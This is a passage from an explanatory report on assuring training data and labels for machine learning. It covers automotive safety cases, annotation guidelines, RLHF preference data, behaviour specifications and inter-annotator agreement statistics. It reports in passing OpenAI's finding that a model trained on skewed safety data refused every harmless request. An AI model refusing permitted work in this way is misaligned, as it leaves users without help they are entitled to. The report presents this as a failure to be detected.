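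The argument about data has two branches. In one, the team argues that its data requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible, with a justification report as evidence. In the other, it shows that the data meet those requirements. AMLAS calls this second check "data validation", though it is verification in the sense used here. Evidence that the labels are accurate can include an analysis of the labeling process (for instance, that at least three people agreed on each label), expert checks of samples, and a diversity of data sources to guard against systematic errors.

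Developers also have to keep a separate set of verification data hidden from the people who build the model. Those who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The quality of these test labels matters as much as that of the training labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. They don't specify whether this changed the training labels, the test labels or both. If the test labels changed, some of the earlier "errors" may have been mistakes in those labels.

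*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete application of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The safety case rests on 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. It requires every pedestrian in the data to have a correct label. Each bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so.

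The team could easily meet these requirements because the simulator draws the pedestrian and so supplies the exact pixels. Borg and colleagues therefore call the accuracy of the data "implicit", though they also checked a sample by hand. The system is also meant to work only in a very small operating domain, a rural single-lane road on a clear day with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the model tested it on 208,884 images kept separate from development. They could report a median position error of 1 centimetre because they had the true position of every pedestrian.

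Even in simulation, a correct label can produce a misleading test result. In one image, the model drew a much smaller box around a pedestrian than the simulator did, and the test counted this as a false detection, with an IoU of 0.3. The simulator's box was probably so large because a single pixel of the pedestrian was visible below the arm. The label met its definition, but if that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response.

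SMIRK's thresholds came from precedent and judgment. The team took the required detection accuracy of 93 per cent from an example in AMLAS, then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. They chose an IoU of 0.5 as the minimum for a correct detection after discussing it using visualisations. These are reasonable sources if nothing better exists, and an assessor who disagrees with a number can see where it came from and challenge it.

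### What carmakers and their suppliers report

Commercial projects rarely have a simulator that supplies perfect labels, and they often buy labels from another company. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry, then discussed the findings at a workshop with 25 participants.

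Companies often had no clear requirements specification for annotation, so the guidelines were ambiguous too. One interviewee described hundreds of annotators interpreting a specification differently, so the same type of object was assigned to one class in one image and another class in the next. The interviewee found this a bigger problem than outlines that were a couple of pixels off. When workshop participants voted on the challenges of annotation, consistency received five of 31 votes, correctness four and pixel precision none. With only one vote between consistency and correctness, this is weak evidence that consistency matters most, but it suggests that practitioners have less trouble with pixel precision.

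Another interviewee asked whether an unsure annotator should guess or mark the object as unclear. The choice matters to a checker because a guess looks like any other label in the file. Some annotators also work to a time limit, such as 20 seconds per image, and a buyer who doesn't know this may overestimate how carefully they looked.

Carmakers press their suppliers for defined quality metrics, but a participant on the supplier side said these are very hard to define. Contracts therefore lack the same thresholds that researchers leave unspecified. Yet the vehicle's safety case needs documentation that traces design decisions back to the data and annotations. If an outside company did the labelling, the carmaker has to judge the labels by what that company discloses about its process.

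Heyn and colleagues recommend specifying both the annotations and the process that produces them. They also advise companies to accept that a data specification emerges only through iteration, which is another reason to tie each acceptance criterion to a version of the specification.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. It states that uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements, so it concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument. One clause covers how to structure and evaluate these arguments. Another covers work on a dataset, from safety analysis through requirements, design, verification and validation to maintenance.

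According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the standard's data clause requires developers to analyse how defects in a dataset could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, identify the root causes and specify countermeasures. They must also ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI system's safety requirements. The dataset requirements specification and the evidence from the safety analysis are work products.

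This approach treats a bad label much as engineers treat a faulty part. If the train's engineers worked this way, they would list "annotators mark only the metal" as a possible defect, work out what the train would do with such a narrow mask, and add a definition and a picture to the guideline. Conformity requires the traceability that the Swedish companies found hard to obtain.

Hawkins applies the specification to a detector of traffic signs, whose labels must enclose the whole sign even if something partly hides it. As evidence, he says the labellers received training on partly hidden signs before they started and the team checked random samples. Here too, he gives no sample size or tolerated error rate. Some accurate labels were also unsuitable because the images came from Germany and the car was for the UK, so the team had to remove signs that don't appear on British roads.

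### Three assumptions and preference data

All of these arguments assume that a label can be right or wrong. Once the engineers have defined "track", a pixel either belongs to it or doesn't, and British regulations specify what a stop sign looks like. Preference data meets this assumption only for some questions, such as the one about ibuprofen and warfarin. If both answers are accurate and an annotator prefers the warmer one, it is unclear what an inspector checking x per cent of the labels should correct.

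They also assume a fixed operating domain. SMIRK's engineers could list the distances, walking speeds and directions their data had to cover, and Schnitzer and colleagues assume a properly defined domain when they discuss robustness. Preference data for a general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary. Users can ask about anything, and during training the model writes answers unlike those annotators compared.

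Finally, the arguments need a trusted test set. The sensitivity test for the train, for example, needs accurate test labels to evaluate its two models. Developers can set aside part of their preference data for testing, but those labels usually come from similar annotators following the same guideline. If the annotators share a mistake, such as preferring the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, the test set contains it too, and a reward model that had learned the mistake would score well. Preference data therefore also lacks a trusted test set, except for questions that an expert can settle independently.

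## What can a labelling guideline specify, and how can it be tested?

Careful annotators will agree on whether an image shows a stop sign, but two polite answers to the same question have no correct ranking unless a labelling guideline defines one. If the guideline states which qualities count and in what order of priority, a checker can verify an annotator's choice against it. This only works if the developer wants annotators to apply the guideline rather than report their own preferences.

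### Applying a view or reporting one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guideline, even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs labels of this kind to enforce a content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset resembles a survey. A researcher needs these labels to study how opinions on hate speech vary.

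The choice between a prescriptive and a descriptive guideline determines what counts as an error. When two annotators disagree in a prescriptive project, either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. In a descriptive project, the same disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to record. An annotator can still click the wrong button, but a checker can't tell that mistake from an unusual opinion.

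Röttger and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 60 annotators, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They divided the annotators at random into three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? With a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
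| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators who were asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators who gave their personal feelings. In this experiment, the detailed rules raised agreement, and asking annotators to be objective did not. This doesn't show that the rules defined hate speech well, since annotators could apply a poor definition just as consistently, but a written definition can at least be challenged.

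### How one rule decides a label

Suppose a user writes, "I've taken sertraline for two years. How do I come off it?" Sertraline is an antidepressant, and stopping it suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Both of the model's answers warn against stopping suddenly. The full answer also lists the symptoms to expect and gives a four-week schedule for reducing the dose, which would be too fast for some patients. It never mentions a doctor. The cautious answer adds only that the user should see whoever prescribed the drug.

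Annotators should choose the full answer if the guideline puts helpfulness first, and the cautious one if it puts harmlessness first. Either label is correct under its own rule, but the two train the reward model in opposite directions. If the guideline says only "choose the better answer", neither label is an error, and each reflects the annotator's own values.

OpenAI used both rules for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The published evaluation instructions allow the more helpful answer to win only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the question is not in a "high stakes domain", a category that includes medical advice. The sertraline question fails the last condition,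 so the cautious answer wins regardless of the other two. The full answer would probably have won under the training rule.

OpenAI disclosed that its labelling instructions changed between training and evaluation. Checkers need to know this because anyone who verified the training labels against the evaluation instructions would count correct labels as errors.

The instructions also weren't entirely prescriptive. Annotators had to settle borderline cases, where a rule would have been most useful, with a descriptive question about which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A developer may have good reasons to leave such cases to personal judgment, but the record should then mark those labels, because a checker has no rule to compare them with.

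### Testing a guideline before the main project

The simplest way to test a guideline is a pilot, in which a few annotators label a small batch and the guideline's writers review every question and disagreement. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that experts in the field define and validate the instructions. Experts can spot subject-matter errors, such as incorrect medical claims, but they are less likely to notice missing rules because they unconsciously fill the gaps from their own knowledge.

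A pilot also has to check the dataset as a whole. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an example from OpenAI. Annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months collected four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for diverse answers but didn't specify how many harmless requests should have a needless refusal among their answers as a bad example. Only a third had one, so the data contained three times as many refusals with good scores as refusals with bad scores. A language model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set.

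The safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, and every label in it may have been correct. Checking individual labels would not have revealed the fault, which the team found only after a full run of reinforcement learning. Counting good and bad refusals in the pilot would have revealed it much earlier.

A stricter test is to have two teams that can't talk to each other label the same items using the guideline. Suppose members of the same team agree on 90 per cent of items, but the two teams agree on only 70 per cent. Each team has probably settled on its own unwritten rules, for instance through a supervisor's answers to questions. The guideline doesn't contain those rules, so a third team couldn't use it to reproduce either set of labels. A developer that hired only one team would see only the 90 per cent agreement and could miss the problem.

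Teams can also count the cases that the guideline doesn't cover by having annotators record which rule decided each label, or "none" if no rule did. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. A "none" option would have let annotators report that no rule covered the user's location, but only if they noticed the problem.

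The sample size limits what such a count can prove. If annotators find no uncovered case in 300 randomly chosen prompts, the true share of uncovered cases could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a project with a million prompts, annotators would then be labelling 10,000 of them without a rule.

### Comparing wordings, pictures and examples

A team that has two drafts of a guideline can give each to a separate group and compare the results. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues did this on a large scale. They wrote three sets of instructions for outlining surgical instruments in video frames:

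- minimal text, with 168 words on seven slides;
- extended text, with 446 words on ten slides, including counterexamples and uncommon cases;
- extended text with pictures, with 961 words on 16 slides.

Four annotation companies and workers from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 234 frames. Each of the five providers labelled every frame four times under each of three sets of instructions, giving 60 labels per frame and 14,040 in all. None of the 864 annotators saw more than one set of instructions, and the researchers answered no questions about the content. The design is therefore close to a two-team test, but with five teams.

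The extended text made no significant difference. At all five providers, the version with pictures reduced severe errors, where an annotator missed at least one instrument completely. The median reduction was 34 per cent compared with extended text alone, and most of the gain came on difficult frames. Once annotators had found an instrument, seeing pictures didn't significantly improve their outlines, so the pictures mainly helped people recognise what to label.

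The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pictures, because the version with pictures also had twice as many words and covered more rare cases. The result for extended text is still a useful warning, because professional annotators surveyed by the same researchers expected comprehensive text to help, and a reviewer who reads only the document would probably expect the same.

For language tasks, the nearest equivalent to a picture is a worked example. The drawback of examples is that annotators who write data themselves tend to repeat their wording. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of which consist of questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73 per cent of the examples in a set of instructions shared one word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61 per cent of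 the items that workers then wrote. In one benchmark, all three examples for questions about the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the questions collected.

"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so some questions would have used it anyway. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten participants to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68 per cent of the questions used "how long", compared with 38 per cent without. For another task, the dominant pattern's share was 32 per cent with examples and 8 per cent without. Ten people is a small sample, but the gaps are large.

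The same patterns appear in the test data, so overall test scores can hide how poorly a model does on items without them. One model for numerical questions, trained only on items with the dominant pattern, scored 76 on test items with that pattern and 32 on the others.

These findings apply more directly to demonstrations than to preference labels. If an annotator reads three example answers that all open with an apology, the answers they write will probably include apologies too. Annotators who choose between two finished answers have less room to copy, but they may need examples to see where a boundary lies. Guidelines for demonstrations should therefore include varied examples, and repeated phrases should be counted in the answers collected. For comparisons, the most useful examples are difficult pairs.

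Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. This should reduce copying, but annotators would no longer all work from the same document, so a checker would need a log of which examples each annotator saw.

### When the policy changes and the labels don't

Even a well-tested guideline goes out of date. A label is stale if it was correct under the guideline version in force when the annotator made it but conflicts with the current one. An auditor who checks a stale label against the old version will rightly pass it.

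To find stale labels, a team needs a record of the guideline version used for each label and the rules changed in each new version. It can then relabel a sample of the affected items and count how many labels flip. Suppose a file has 50,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them concern self-harm, and a new version changes the rule on that subject. If 30 per cent of a sample from those 2,000 flip, about 600 labels are stale, or 1.2 per cent of the file. Errors in a share that small can affect a model's behaviour, as when the wrong balance in 1 per cent of the data was enough to make OpenAI's model refuse everything.

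OpenAI cited outdated labels as one reason for changing its method in 2024. Its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warns that feedback already collected might become outdated if safety policies change. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat that the company spent a lot of time discussing the nuances of a policy and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved" (*AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*). Mu and colleagues also used a reward model trained on outdated safety data to train a language model, which refused too many harmless requests.

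With rule-based rewards, a language model checks each answer against short written statements, such as "contains a short apology", and the results adjust the reward during training. When the policy changes, developers edit the rules instead of collecting thousands of new labels. OpenAI's researchers still labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the checking model's instructions. A new policy can make those labels outdated too, but there are few enough to review in full.

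### Published behaviour specifications

A labelling guideline should trace back to a requirement. Chatbot developers used to keep these requirements mostly internal, but in May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents it as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. One example illustrates the rule that a model should give information without giving regulated medical advice. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The ideal answer explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor, while the non-ideal answer only gives a diagnosis.

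Both sertraline answers fall short of this, because the full one comes close to a prescription and the cautious one gives hardly any information. A behaviour specification describes the answer a developer wants, but annotators often have to rank two answers that both fall short of it, so they also need a guideline that specifies which failing is worse.

Later versions of the Model Spec are more useful for borderline cases. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec contains firm rules, defaults users can override, lists of considerations to weigh, and pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers, often to prompts near a decision boundary. It doesn't include every internal policy distinction, and it usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead. A checker therefore can't treat it as the guideline that annotators used.

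The Model Spec's public history helps with stale labels. In February 2025, OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would publish new versions in a public repository. Its *Model Release Notes* record four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The September 2025 update replaced the earlier refusal style with "safe completion", which is meant to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. That change may have made some labels from the 2024 experiments by Mu and colleagues stale, since annotators were to score a refusal of a criminal request 7 out of 7 if it consisted of a brief apology and a statement of inability to help.

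Anthropic and Google also publish behavioural guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the three companies' documents, using 2,360 prompts and other models as judges. It found consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. A checker can compare labels or a model's behaviour with a published specification, but the specification isn't evidence that either follows it.

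### Rubrics for single prompts

A general guideline has to cover every prompt, whereas a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets it.

A rubric for the sertraline question might look like this, with two possible sets of points:

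| Criterion | Which answer meets it | Points if safety comes first | Points if completeness comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against stopping suddenly | Both | +5 | +5 |
| Refers the user to the prescriber | Cautious | +5 | +5 |
| Lists withdrawal symptoms | Full | +4 | +4 |
| Gives a schedule without knowing the dose | Full | −6 | +3 |

The cautious answer wins 10 points to 3 when safety comes first, and the full answer wins 12 to 10 when completeness does. The rubric turns most of the annotator's work into yes-or-no questions that a second person can check. It also turns the order of priorities into a number that someone still has to choose, but that anyone can see and dispute.

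Experts can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Because the criteria are general, the result is weaker evidence about criteria written for a single prompt.

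HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55 to 75 per cent. Physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases, and 94 per cent of cases had just two graders, which implies agreement slightly above that range, so the published range was probably calculated differently. Much of even the higher figure could be due to chance, because the physicians answered "met" 77 per cent of the time, and two people answering "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65 per cent of cases.

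Better wording of the criteria might not reduce disagreement much. Differences between the criteria accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed. But all 34 criteria came from the same careful process, so this doesn't show that a carelessly written criterion would work equally well.

Unclear prompts are a more promising place to start. Graders disagreed on 28 per cent of cases where a separate group of physicians had found missing context or ambiguous phrasing. They disagreed on 13 per cent where there was no uncertainty, and on the same share where medicine had no settled answer. A guideline could reduce the disagreement over unclear prompts by specifying what a good answer does when a detail is missing, such as the dose the sertraline user didn't give.

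The gain would be limited because these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest depends on the particular combination of answer and criterion, and none of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested predicts it well. Some of it may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

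## What does agreement between annotators show?

Much of the agreement between annotators can be due to chance, as with the physicians who graded HealthBench answers, so a reader has to compare an agreement figure with the agreement expected by chance before drawing conclusions from it. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do this. When nearly all labels are the same, the results can differ enough that the choice of method decides whether the labels pass or fail.

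### Three ways to correct for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is usually written p_o, for observed agreement. If both annotators label every item, the three common coefficients that correct for chance have the same form:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. The coefficients differ only in p_e:

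| Coefficient | Chance agreement p_e, summed over the categories k | Underlying idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Σ p_1k × p_2k | Each annotator hands out labels at random, at their own usual rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / n(n − 1) | Someone draws two labels at random from the pool of all labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1) | Annotators guess on some items only, and seldom when one label dominates |

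In the first formula, p_1k and p_2k are the shares of the first and second annotators' labels that fall in category k. In the second, n is the total number of labels from both annotators, and n_k is the number in category k. In the third, π_k is the average of p_1k and p_2k, and q is the number of categories.

To estimate chance agreement for AC1, Gwet assumes that an annotator who guesses picks each of the q categories equally often, so a guess matches another label 1 time in q. He multiplies this by an estimate of how often annotators guess, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly across the categories. If 94 per cent of labels are "safe", the estimated rate of guessing is low.

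Reports on preference data use several measures of agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted form of AC1, count near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement.

### Two datasets of 100 items

Suppose two annotators choose between answers A and B for 100 prompts. They then mark 100 other answers as safe or unsafe.

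| | Preferences (A or B) | Safety labels (safe or unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first label | 40 | 90 |
| Both give the second label | 35 | 2 |
| Annotator 1 gives the first, annotator 2 the second | 12 | 4 |
| Annotator 1 gives the second, annotator 2 the first | 13 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 75% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

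For the preferences, annotator 1 chose A 52 times and annotator 2 chose it 53 times. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.52 × 0.53 + 0.48 × 0.47, or 0.501, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or 0.50. The other two coefficients have a chance term of 0.499, so all three round to 0.50.

For the safety labels, each annotator marked 94 of the 100 items "safe". Kappa's chance agreement is therefore 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. The observed agreement of 0.92 is barely higher, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Alpha is almost the same, with chance agreement calculated from the pooled 188 "safe" and 12 "unsafe" labels. AC1's chance agreement is only 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

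If a contract requires "chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.60", the safety labels fail under kappa or alpha but pass easily under AC1. An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify the coefficient before anyone sees the labels.

There is a reasonable case for AC1, which *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) used because it is usually more robust than kappa when ratings are highly skewed. Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the 92 agreements were split evenly between safe and unsafe, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.84.

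But a safety project needs its annotators to recognise unsafe answers, and here they mostly disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Each annotator marked six answers as unsafe, but only two were marked by both. An AC1 of 0.91 does not show this disagreement. The best solution is to publish the four counts with the coefficient and include more suspected unsafe answers in the sample.

Kappa can also mislead, because it can be near zero even when annotators almost always agree. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should apply a preference it remembers about a user, had two annotators judge 400 situations. They agreed 99.25 per cent of the time on whether the preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. They agreed nearly as often, 97.75 per cent of the time, on whether the user's request was natural and answerable, but kappa was −0.010.

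The second kappa is so low because one annotator rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree 97.77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did. On a third question, both annotators answered "yes" all 400 times, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero). These results provide no evidence that the annotators could recognise a bad request, though they don't show that the annotators were careless.

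### Where the thresholds come from

Papers that call their agreement "moderate" or "substantial" usually take the words from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch. On their scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. They introduced the scale to discuss an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Fleiss used different cutoffs, 0.40 and 0.75.

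Krippendorff's convention comes from content analysis, in which researchers classify material such as newspaper articles. Under this convention, researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff also advised researchers to choose the minimum alpha according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

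The same agreement score can be interpreted differently under different conventions. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alpha of 0.701 as "substantial" agreement, a term from Landis and Koch's scale for kappa. Under Krippendorff's convention for alpha, that score would support only tentative conclusions.

A project could instead derive a threshold from the error rate it can tolerate. Suppose every pair has a right answer, A and B are right equally often, and each annotator independently makes a mistake with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p_o is (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa simplifies to (1 − 2e)².

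A kappa of 0.50 then corresponds to an error rate of about 15 per cent per annotator, 0.60 to 11 per cent and 0.80 to 5 per cent. A team can defend an error rate in an assurance argument more easily than the word "substantial". The most doubtful assumption behind the conversion is that annotators make mistakes independently.

### What preference datasets report

OpenAI and Anthropic reported agreement in their early data as simple percentages. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives one agreement rate for those who produced the training data and another for a held-out group that OpenAI hired without its screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers.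 Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used Gwet's coefficients, but for evaluations of finished models rather than for training preferences.

Recent releases more often correct agreement figures for chance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's open dataset of judgments on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. *Reward Lightning* (2026) covers generated videos, *PADMÉ* (2026) has pairs for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has pairs of answers to legal questions.

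| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rank four to nine answers | Training group; held-out group | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Choose the more helpful, or more harmful, of two answers | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 comparisons | About 63% |
| *Llama 2*, helpfulness | Evaluate models on a seven-point scale | Three per comparison | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 |
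| *Llama 2*, safety | Rate answers on a five-point scale | Three per answer | AC1/AC2 0.70 to 0.95 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Say which answer is better, and by how much | Three to five per comparison, from a pool of over 6,400 | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |
| *Omni-Reward* | Choose A, B or a tie under a written criterion | Three PhD students | Alpha 0.701 |
| Lv and colleagues | Choose the better of two research reports | Three per pair, from 16 experts | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
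| *Reward Lightning* | Win, tie or loss between two videos | Trained team, 1,000 sampled pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 |
| *PADMÉ* | Choose within a pair | Three, 150 pairs | Alpha 0.350 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Compare two legal answers | Double-blind check of 5% of pairs | About 80% |

Ranking these datasets by their figures would be a mistake. Even the percentages aren't comparable if the number of options differs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers agreed on about 60 per cent of four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. Corrected for chance, that is 0.35 / 0.75, or 0.47. On an evenly balanced two-way task, agreement would have to be 73 per cent to reach the same level. Anthropic's 63 per cent corresponds to about 0.26.

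HelpSteer3-Preference measures agreement with quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size. If one annotator finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, the penalty is small, and no larger than for a difference between "slightly better" and "much better" for the same answer. But the first pair of labels would give opposite training signals to a reward model trained on which answer won. A weighted kappa of 0.890 therefore can't be compared directly with Lv and colleagues' unweighted 0.428.

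Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from obvious choices. Their kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts. In *Llama 2*, agreement on helpfulness was lowest when the two models were closely matched. Its safety coefficients were higher for models that had few safety violations, but AC1's formula would produce part of that difference even if the annotators' skill stayed the same.

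Whose labels are compared also matters. Anthropic's figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, while most of the others compare annotators with their peers. InstructGPT's held-out annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, so higher agreement isn't necessarily evidence of better selection. Agreement can also vary within a panel, which a single figure doesn't show. In *PADMÉ*, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 depending on which annotators were compared.

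### How to raise the number without better labels

The easiest way to raise agreement between annotators is to choose easier items. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model. They agreed on about 80 per cent of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human one. A project that started with an even mix and then dropped the hard comparisons would raise agreement from about 72 to 80 per cent, even if its annotators were no better at the task.

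Asking a narrower question also raises agreement. When crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) gave one overall preference, they agreed 61.65 per cent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. This may be a real improvement, because annotators no longer have to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. The developer makes that decision during training instead, and the higher agreement doesn't show that the developer chose the right balance.

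Discussion has a larger effect on agreement. The OpenAI researchers who agreed on 65 to 80 per cent of summary comparisons agreed on about 95 per cent of cases they had discussed. Discussion can correct real mistakes, but it can also let the most confident person decide the label. Showing everyone the same AI suggestion can also raise agreement.

Annotators can legitimately train together before the main project, provided that they then label new items independently. The *Reward Lightning* team did this, repeating calibration rounds until agreement stabilised and then measuring it on 1,000 randomly sampled pairs held back for the purpose. The result covers only one team, so it can't replace testing the guideline with a second team.

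Dropping disagreements is the most powerful way to inflate agreement. If three people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least two of them will always match. A team that keeps only two matching labels for each item can therefore report 100 per cent agreement even when the labels are random.

Nvidia's figures show how much filtering can change a real dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five judgments per task, using the same scale as the later dataset. They report three values of weighted kappa:

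| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three most similar judgments per task and dropping tasks where these were still far apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping tasks with an average preference that rounded to zero | 0.878 |

The first filter removed 10 per cent of tasks, and the second removed 22 per cent of the rest. Together they removed about three in ten tasks, but no annotator changed a judgment. Publishing all three values was good practice because it lets readers see what the filtering did.

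The earlier ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) are harder to interpret. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the supplier put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews. Some of that rise probably reflects corrected mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* credits its agreement of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together. Working out how much recruitment and quality control contributed would require the agreement figure from before filtering.

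*Omni-Reward* has a more basic problem, because it doesn't specify which samples its alpha of 0.701 covers. The annotators, who were also authors of the paper, first discarded 23 per cent of the samples because the written criteria were unsuitable, then another 15 per cent because they couldn't reach a consensus on the preferred answer. The paper adds the two figures to give 38 per cent, so both are shares of the original total, and the second removal took out about a fifth of the samples that reached the preference stage.

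Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of labels were A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent ties, and that every sample removed at the second stage had received three different labels. If the alpha of 0.701 covers only the samples that remained, alpha before the removal would have been roughly 0.45. If it covers all the samples at that stage, the removed ones would account for essentially all the disagreement, and annotators would have been almost unanimous on the published benchmark.

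Filtering training data doesn't always help, though developers may still have good reasons to do it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than others, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement didn't help either.

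### Agreement and accuracy

If annotators make independent mistakes, collecting more labels for each item helps. In the same OpenAI project, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. This is close to the roughly 78 per cent expected from independent mistakes, which suggests that much of the disagreement was random.

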